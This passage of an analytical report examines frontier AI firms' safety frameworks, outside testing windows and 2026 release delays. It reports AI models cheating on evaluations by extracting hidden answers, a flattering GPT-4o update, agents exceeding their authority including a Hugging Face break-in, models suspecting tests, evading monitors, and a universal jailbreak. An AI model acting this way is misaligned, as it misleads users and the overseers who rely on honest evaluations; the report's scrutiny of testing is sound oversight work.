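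Customers appear to respond to relative quality. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, attributed the drop largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others, though he mentioned claims that demand is also seasonal. One quarter of data is not enough to separate the two explanations.

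A prospectus is better evidence of what a company could lose than of how it behaves, because lawyers write the risk section partly to protect the company from later lawsuits and list many things that may never happen. Anthropic's warning shows that it recognised the conflict between safety measures and speed, but not that anyone cut a test short. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company did admit that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

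In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton professor David Hsu saw a governance problem in the filing, not just an ordinary technology risk. He objected that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

### OpenAI's rule about less careful rivals

OpenAI's written rules, the 2025 Preparedness Framework, also allow the company to change its safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI reasons that if another developer released a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards, the danger to everyone would increase, and OpenAI's own precautions could do less to reduce it.

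If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability. It must first conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

It makes some sense for a company to consider rivals' models when it sets its own safeguards. Suppose that anyone can download a rival's model that helps with a certain kind of cyberattack. A strict filter at OpenAI might then stop few attackers, because they would use the other model, while still blocking legitimate security researchers.

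The argument is weaker if the two models are not good substitutes. An attacker may lack the hardware or skill to run a downloaded model, or may get further with OpenAI's tools. Using the rival's safeguards as a floor could also allow a large reduction in protection. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could go down to 65% and still be more protective. OpenAI presents the condition that it stay more protective than the rival as a way to avoid a race to the bottom, but the condition allows its safeguards to fall almost to the rival's level. Whether OpenAI could really lower them that far depends on its leadership's judgement about overall risk, which the leadership makes under pressure from the same rival.

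The conditions for using the rule may also arise often. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. If open models are four months behind in cybersecurity, as they are in general ability, some could have reached that level by the summer, with safeguards that any user can remove.

Yet OpenAI does not appear to have announced an adjustment under this rule. When it released Astra, it defended the decision by citing the strength of its own safeguards.

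Rivals can also affect a sign-off less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and what is publicly known about their safeguards. The requirement to announce an adjustment does not cover this routine part of the review. A careless release by another company could therefore make an OpenAI model's residual risk look more acceptable, and outsiders might not find out.

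### Anthropic's change to its promise to pause

Competition affects whether Anthropic will pause development. The company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

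The main argument for such a condition is that a pause by one careful company may hand the lead to a less careful one. Anthropic similarly warned in its prospectus that other developers might not adopt comparable safety measures and that its own approach might not fully deal with the resulting risks. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow development of its most capable models on its own, and wanted any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

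An economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) partly supports this argument. It follows three labs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs take 18 months if they race, and 69 months under a common rule that limits how much of their computing power they put into making models more capable. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down by less, and risk across the industry falls by less than it would under the common rule.

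Gan traces the racing to two causes. Each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and each hopes to win customers by being first. Competition for customers accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and about 44% if the chance is 25%. These percentages are averages because each cause's share depends on which cause is removed first.

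These figures are weak evidence because the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not from measurements. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose the racing speed assumed at the start, which partly builds in a large role for the contest. The finding about a single lab is more useful here. In this case, one company's restraint still achieves something, though much less than a common rule.

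The strongest reason to distrust Anthropic's condition is that companies in a close race rarely have a significant lead. If every company promises to pause only when it is well ahead, none has to pause when they are level. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes the fewest precautions when the companies are level. A firm promise to stop might also influence what rivals expect. Fudenberg and Koh found that racing and restraint are both stable at moderate levels of danger, where each company's choice depends on what it expects of the other. A company that promises nothing gives its rival little reason to expect restraint.

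Critics have attacked Anthropic's wider strategy on similar grounds. Mowshowitz accused the company of playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the months before December 2026, and that some of them argued it had pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies to such criticism that a safety-focused company at the frontier can raise standards for everyone, and that a complete halt to AI development is neither realistic nor desirable.

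The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a veto over decisions based on marginal risk, which is one check on such reasoning. Anthropic appears never to have publicly named a competitor's position as its reason not to pause. In November 2026 it delayed training its next model, with no obvious obligation to do so. But after the October filing, Mowshowitz had judged Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to be clearly the best model available, at least for the moment, so the delay is weak evidence of what the company would do if a competitor were ahead.

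### Does the market reward safety?

Anthropic told investors that it expected safety to make money in the long run, whereas the argument so far assumes that safety costs a company money. Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic believed building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI was a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it".

Competition could plausibly encourage some kinds of safety. A business that lets an AI agent handle its email will notice if the agent oversteps its authority, as OpenAI's "dots" sometimes did in tests. The business may pay more for an agent that doesn't. A serious incident could also damage the developer's brand, as Anthropic acknowledged in its list of risks.

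Frontier safety frameworks mainly address harm to people other than the customer, and customers have much less reason to pay for protection against that. A filter that stops someone from designing a biological weapon doesn't help a law firm summarise its contracts, and it may annoy the firm if it occasionally blocks a harmless question.

Each company's reputation also depends on how the others behave. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, even if its own models had done no harm. This reduces the reward for being careful, because a careful company may suffer for a rival's mistake and a careless one benefits from the trust that others have earned.

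In its draft prospectus, Anthropic described the returns on its safety investments as unclear, which is less confident than its statement of belief suggests. It had separately reported that safety work received about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July. Investors can punish caution as well as reward it. Before the company listed its shares, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggested that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, analysts might decide that Anthropic was slow and too safe, even if it had made the right decision.

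On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan. Investors may have been rewarding the company for being careful, though the rise alone doesn't show this.

Investors may have been reacting to something other than the delay. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts called them overblown, but investors who believed them might have bought shares because the company's technology seemed far ahead. In the post announcing the delay, Amodei also proposed rules for the whole industry, including independent tests and a waiting period before a company could use a much more powerful model to build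 the next one. Investors might have welcomed the prospect of competitors having to slow down too, rather than rewarding Anthropic for slowing down alone.

The shares had also been trading for less than two weeks, so there was little history to show how much they normally moved in a day. Estimates of Anthropic's value had already fallen by a quarter, from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion by the time of the October filing. A 7% move at the opening of one day's trading is small by comparison.

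To measure the effect of the delay, an economist would subtract the same-day movement of the market and of similar companies from the change in share price, and repeat this for many delays at many developers. Few such cases exist, because most of Anthropic's main rivals are private or, like Google, so large that one AI model hardly moves the share price. Even a clear pattern of rising prices would show only that delays were good for shareholders, not whether the extra weeks made the models safer.

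## How much time and evidence do reviewers get before a release?

Since September 2024, outside evaluators have typically had between three working days and three weeks to test a new AI model before its release. This range covers only cases where the developer or evaluator published the figure, and often neither did. The developer's own staff can start earlier, while the model is still in training, but only outside evaluators provide test results that don't come from the company hoping to release the model.

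The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen then made spot checks and corrections, so the list should be treated with some caution. The entries for GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max agree with what METR published about its own work, and the entry for GPT-5.5 agrees with a report by SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks from AI. The other entries depend on miclchen's quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports. The table adds a rough count of working days, calculated from the dates.

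| Model and release | Outside evaluator | Time with the model before release | Working days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Invited experts | Recruitment began in August 2022; length of access not stated | Unknown | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" | Unknown | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Invited experts | About ten weeks, inferred from the dates | About 50 | miclchen |
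| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing; access began four weeks before release | 15 | miclchen, METR |
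| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week | 5 at most | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | "Two weeks", 4 to 14 November | 9 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, 2 to 9 April | 6 | SecureBio |
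| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Unknown | METR |

*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations through Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but it gives only publication dates.

### The 20-day standard

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most systemic risks and methods of evaluation, as quoted by miclchen. Of the ten windows in the table since September 2024 that have a stated length, none reached 20 business days and five lasted a working week or less. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had 15% of the recommended time for Claude Opus 4.6.

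GPT-5 came closest. METR received the model on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 working days before its release, and shared preliminary results on 1 August. Testing took less than the full period because OpenAI needed time to read the results before launch.

These figures do not prove that any company broke the Code. Half the models in the table came out before the Code existed, and a company could spend 20 days on its own evaluations while giving an outsider only a week. The Code's wording also leaves room for exceptions, as does that of AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations. AEF-1 describes 20 business days as often necessary for "substantially novel systems", so a developer might argue that a modest update needs less.

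That argument has some merit. METR had already studied GPT-5 for three weeks when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on it. But METR reached that judgement by testing the new model. If a company shortens the window because it expects a small change, the evaluator is less likely to notice if the change is large.

### What the evaluators did with the time

The length of a testing window can be misleading, because the model may change while the evaluators have it. According to METR's dated account of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it received an early checkpoint (a saved version of a model in development) on 4 November 2025 and a newer one three days later. On 11 November it learned that the newer checkpoint was to be the final one. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI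 a preliminary report on 14 November, so the two-week window left about two days for testing between the warning and that report. Apart from results explicitly tied to the early checkpoint, the findings METR later published came from testing after the warning.

METR also relied on answers it had not independently verified, such as OpenAI's statement that training had not directly pushed the model to hide its reasoning. METR received OpenAI's answers to the most important questions on 10 November.

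METR could work so quickly because its tests already existed. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about 170 tasks, mostly in software, for which it had estimates of how long a skilled person would take. It then calculated the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The result was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Reusing tests saves time and lets reviewers compare models, but it works only while the old tests can still measure the new model's abilities.

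METR (2026) reported in June that it could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model scored about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. More days with the same tasks would have helped little, because METR needed better tasks, which evaluators have to build before they receive the model.

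SecureBio also spent most of its eight days with GPT-5.5 on prepared tests. It ran seven sets of them, and three experts questioned the model by hand for about 22 hours in total. The newer of the two checkpoints it tested beat nearly every human expert on the knowledge tests. Results on a set of protein-design tasks were less clear because the model refused so many of them. A release decision depends partly on whether a determined user could get round the refusals, but SecureBio did not test this systematically and remained uncertain about it. OpenAI said the checkpoints differed slightly from the model it released, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released version.

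Short testing windows look less alarming given that several groups usually test at once. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes a developer that used at least nine outside groups, although none had continuous access for more than three weeks. Companies also gather evidence in other ways. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real uses before the release. Releasing a model in stages can also leave time for more tests. OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, and planned to make it generally available some weeks later, according to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

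The kind of access matters as much as the number of days, because an evaluator who can read a model's reasoning for a week may learn more than one who can only send it questions for a month. In *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, the AI policy publication Transformer quoted METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as saying that OpenAI had given evaluators much more access to GPT-5 than usual, which allowed a more meaningful evaluation. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

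### Complaints about shortened testing

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Yet GPT-4o has the longest window in the table. The Post's report and the table can both be true, because outside experts tested unfinished versions from early March, while OpenAI's staff had to do the final tests on a nearly finished model. Some outside testing continued until late June, six weeks after the launch.

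The next complaint came in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers "just a few days" for evaluations that had once taken weeks or months, according to a summary in EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*. The same summary says testing for o3 lasted less than a week, whereas METR reported having three weeks for its own work on that model. METR's figure shows that not every tester was limited to less than a week, but OpenAI may have given others less time.

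OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That is reasonable for tests a computer can run and mark, but automation does less for slower methods. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists methods such as having experts try to break a model's safeguards and studying how much a model helps real people with a task. Those studies require recruiting volunteers, training them and watching them work, which nobody can do in three days.

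Better safeguards also take longer to test. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of request, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. If experts fail to break a well-protected model in three days, the model may be safe, or the experts may have needed more time.

Some people inside the companies object to outside testing for a different reason. An employee quoted in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* called the evaluators "very slow" and claimed that his or her company was far better at drawing out what a model can do. The developer does know its model best, but that is at least as much a reason to help the evaluators, for example with better tools and earlier access, as it is to do without them.

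The most recent complaints suggest that evaluators have often lacked such help. In July 2026 some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and their usage was capped, so they could not run large tests in the time available. Axios did not name the companies responsible or print a reply from them about the lack of time.

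Good tests are also becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test that would use unpublished flaws. He told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said evaluators get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

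### Evidence missing at launch

Companies sometimes release a model before the evidence is ready. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers or users, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo received the first version, and Apollo's testing window was shorter than that. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take "a significant amount of time", according to Anthropic's system card as quoted by miclchen.

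Apollo's decision meant Anthropic had to decide without an outside judgement on whether the model would deceive people, but it was not a finding that the model was dangerous. Apollo's later work on GPT-5.5 suggests why such experiments can be slow. OpenAI reported that in one test that gave the model a reason to underperform, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate signs in 52% of samples that it suspected a test. An evaluator then has to work out whether the model would behave as well when it did not suspect one.

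Anthropic (2026) did not publish its report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage work until 10 February, five days after the launch, and an outside review by METR (2026) followed in March. Leadership may have seen a draft before it approved the release, but outside readers could not challenge the report's argument until customers were already using the model. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, argued more broadly that capabilities were advancing much faster than Anthropic's ability to maintain its formal testing procedures.

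In six hours of work, UK AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that got the model to produce forbidden material for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify the final safeguards before launch.

OpenAI reported that these safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its separate campaigns with outside testers had found and verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) fairly objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for it. Even if the report is accurate, experts might still have found a new jailbreak with another six hours of work. A second attempt by UK AISI could have tested this.

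Some models have come out without a safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. A company that publishes no card may still have tested the model and kept the results private, but outsiders cannot check whether the evidence was adequate. A card that appears weeks later cannot help the first customers decide whether to use the model.

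### Are the windows getting shorter?

The table's figures for GPT-4 (months) and GPT-5.5 (days) measure different things, so they are not directly comparable. The seven months for GPT-4 run from when OpenAI started recruiting experts to the launch, and those experts explored the model with few ready-made tests. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 cover only the time it had access to the model, and its tests were already built.

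Comparisons are fairer when they follow one evaluator at one company. METR had 6 days with OpenAI's o1-preview, 7 with GPT-4.5, two to three weeks with o3, three weeks with GPT-5 and less than two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its time with OpenAI's models grew for a year and then shrank. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models went from under a week to eight days and then to three working days. The last figure is strikingly low, but it could reflect one rushed launch.

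The undisclosed windows could be shorter or longer than the published ones, since a company has little reason to advertise that it gave an evaluator only two days, and an evaluator with two months may not think to mention it. The testers who spoke to Axios described a decline they had seen first-hand, but they also want more access and gave no comparable figures. The published data show that many windows are short, but not that windows in general are shrinking. To settle the question, developers would have to publish when each evaluator first got access, when it got the final version and when it produced its last results.

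Even a review window of constant length may produce weaker evidence over time if models get better at recognising tests and their safeguards take longer to break. Some evaluators therefore want to start earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued after the Hugging Face break-in that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. METR concluded from its work on GPT-5.6 Sol that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether a model has merely learned to evade its monitors. Evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to determine that.

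## What have firms done when safety findings conflicted with launch plans?

AI companies have sometimes launched a model despite doubts about it and sometimes held one back. The best-known launches despite doubts date from 2022 and 2025. In most of the cases that became public in 2026, the company held back. Anthropic kept a powerful model from the public for about four months, OpenAI stopped some of its training and later shelved a planned release, and Anthropic postponed the training of its next model.

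### Going ahead: an early GPT-4 and a flattering ChatGPT

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, meant to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. In late 2022, months before GPT-4 launched, Microsoft tested an early version of the model on some Bing users in India. The board had not reviewed the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had used an early version and said the board had approved them afterwards.

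Nobody had asked the reviewers in this case, so they had made no decision to overrule. Kokotajlo also claimed that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after hearing that Bing was behaving strangely towards users. Microsoft disputed his account, and the public still does not know who at the company decided to start without the board.

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, although some expert testers who had tried it by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Results looked good in automated tests and in A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the company considered withholding the update because of the testers' impressions alone, but decided to launch it. The account does not name the person who made the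 decision.

OpenAI released the update on 25 April. Users quickly noticed that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which OpenAI acknowledged could be a safety problem for people in poor mental health. The company changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, then withdrew the update within days and later called the launch the wrong decision.

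The good test results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because people tend to like being agreed with, and the model's sycophancy may have raised its scores. In its first explanation, which a user reposted on the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The A/B tests also covered only a small number of users, while 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

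The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers (Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*). That is a little easier to say in hindsight, because the testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem, some were more worried about tone and style, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. A company that cancelled every launch over an uneasy feeling would release very little, but OpenAI could have taken a few more days to find out what was bothering its testers.

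OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reported that the company would go further and test for behaviour and personality problems as it would for any other safety risk. The pressure came from measures of how much users liked the product, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a rival's launch hurried the decision.

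### Anthropic keeps Mythos from the public

A year later, Anthropic's tests showed much clearer signs of danger. The company announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In a passage quoted in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* (Romero, 2026), Anthropic warned that the consequences for the economy, public safety and national security could be severe once such abilities spread.

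Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Instead it started Project Glasswing, a closed programme that gave roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool.

The public learned only in October how long Anthropic had held the model back, when Amodei answered a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic first had models of the Mythos class in February and did not make them generally available until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were in place. He estimated that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

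Four months is more than twice the typical lead of seven weeks at the top of Epoch AI's index, so the delay could have put Anthropic at a large competitive disadvantage. The benefit is harder to estimate. By October, Anthropic was reporting that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Defenders therefore had limited time to fix flaws before attackers could use a comparable model, and the delay meant that attackers lacked general access to Mythos for more of that time. However, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a programmer's blog.

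Some observers doubted Anthropic's motives. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" had become a way to advertise "most powerful", and whether the talk of danger hid a shortage of computing power to serve the model to everyone. Mowshowitz admitted he was taking Anthropic's word for the danger, but he found the claim credible because the company had publicly identified many flaws, the biggest technology and security firms were cooperating with it, and a bluff would have backfired quickly (thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*).

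That is a good reason to believe the danger was real, but it does not rule out the other motives. A company can have a dangerous model and also lack the chips to sell it widely and welcome the publicity. If chips were short, Anthropic gave up less by waiting than Amodei's estimate suggests.

### OpenAI stops training and limits Astra

OpenAI's delays in the summer of 2026 had two separate causes: a July break-in at Hugging Face by agents taking a cybersecurity test, and an August finding that a different model, GPT-6 Astra, might have Critical cyber ability.

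OpenAI used the two-week training pause after the break-in to isolate its training systems better, tighten their network controls, expand monitoring and raise its standards for alignment. Smaller training runs then continued under stricter controls. The main run for future versions of Astra stayed on hold until 28 August, and the company was still holding back some smaller experiments when it published its account on 1 September.

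After the Critical finding, OpenAI restricted Astra's use inside the company and, after the launch, access to its most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction for legitimate users than it ultimately wanted, including interruptions to work unrelated to cybersecurity. It also monitored every external session in which Astra used tools, which OpenAI said took significant computing power. Caution can therefore burden a company and its users after a launch, in addition to delaying it.

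OpenAI acknowledged that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but outsiders cannot measure the delay because the company had announced no earlier launch date. It is also unclear how much the training pause delayed the model. A two-week pause may delay a model by two weeks, or by much less if researchers use the time for work they would have had to do anyway.

People can also disagree about whether the new safeguards were enough, because OpenAI wrote at least some of the requirements and then judged whether it had met them. OpenAI reported that, in retrospective tests, the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. This is reassuring about the public product but suggests that the company's test environment was less well protected than its customers' chats.

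### A shelved model and a limited launch

Less than four weeks after Astra came out, OpenAI stopped the release of its successor. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns OpenAI's researchers had raised about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned a public release in October, but that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

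The researchers' concerns prevailed here, unlike the testers' doubts about GPT-4o. The evidence also differed. GPT-4o's testers had a feeling they could not explain, while GPT-6.1 Astra failed at something OpenAI was testing for. Two months earlier, agents that exceeded their authority had caused the company's most serious incident. These reports do not identify who made the final decision or what the advisory group recommended.

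OpenAI continued its other launches, releasing its dots agents, which run on Astra, the day after the reported halt. A company with a strong product already on sale can hold back its next model and still offer customers something new.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon is a less informative case. 9to5Google reported that Google announced the model on 30 September and restricted access at first. A limited launch does not prove that reviewers found a problem, because companies also release models in stages to see how they perform or to avoid overloading their computers. Outsiders cannot tell whether safety concerns changed the plan without an account of what Google's reviewers found and recommended. The restriction does not seem to have slowed Google's other model releases. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, which is not a strong source, counted four Gemini 4 models released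 between mid-October and 18 November.

### Anthropic postpones a training run

Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. As far as is publicly known, no safety test had failed. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it.

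During the delay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, Nolan reported. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company also set up restricted computing systems for its most sensitive weights, reviewed its training data and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress was not satisfactory by January.

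Anthropic's CEO called a six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Six weeks is nearly as long as a typical lead in Epoch AI's data. But the delay to the launch could be more or less than six weeks. Researchers who keep running small experiments may start training in January with a better plan than they had in November, while the staff who moved to security are no longer available to speed up the work.

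Tech Trenches raised a more basic objection, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts. Tech Trenches still believed that the company had delayed something, because Anthropic disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic wrote there that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights.

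The earlier disclosure also makes it harder to credit the delay for the rise in Anthropic's share price on 30 November, because investors had been able to read about the delay for five weeks. The shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. But MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how investors value caution. Anthropic also decided on the delay before it went public, so it cannot have been responding to its shareholders' reaction.

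### Which stage did each company delay?

Amodei described three decisions in Anthropic's announcement. One was a six-week delay to the pretraining of its next model, which some reports presented as a delay to the release of its latest model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his description of the other two. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were good enough. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.

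The table separates the delays of 2026 by stage.

| Case | Training | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of the Mythos class | No known delay | No known delay | About four months, with access for selected partners |
| GPT-6 Astra | Some training stopped for two weeks; larger runs for future versions held back for longer | Work that did not meet stricter controls paused in August | Delayed by an unknown amount, then limited |
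| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not reported | Not reported | Planned October release shelved |
| Gemini 4 Argon | No known delay | No known delay | Restricted at first |
| Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Later as a result | Later as a result |
| Other Anthropic frontier models | No known delay | Full use of one model delayed, length unknown | Some releases paused until filters improve |

A delay protects people only from the risks of the stage it delays. Keeping a model from the public helps a great deal if the danger is that criminals will use it to attack hospitals, but a later release date does nothing to stop the model from breaking out of a test, because the test takes place inside the company. The Hugging Face break-in was a danger of the second kind.

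Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than the ones on sale, according to an Axios report relayed by Business Today. Axios, which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, also reported that some employees wanted to stop training new models altogether. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

A company also gives up less when it delays only the public release. It loses sales, but if its staff can use the new model, it may still gain on its competitors in research. It may even gain more than it would from a quick release, since rivals cannot study the unreleased model. METR's researchers, who examined Anthropic from the inside, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from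 AI.

Delays to training and internal use are therefore better evidence that a company is willing to fall behind. They are also the hardest for outsiders to check, because customers notice when a promised product is late, but only insiders know whether a training run was delayed.

Without dates or model names, outsiders can't tell which launches Anthropic gave up in its pause on general releases. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, according to Tech Trenches. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also reported continued updates to the company's best models in recent months. These releases could be consistent with the pause if it began afterwards or covered only models above a certain level.

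### Why did the companies wait?

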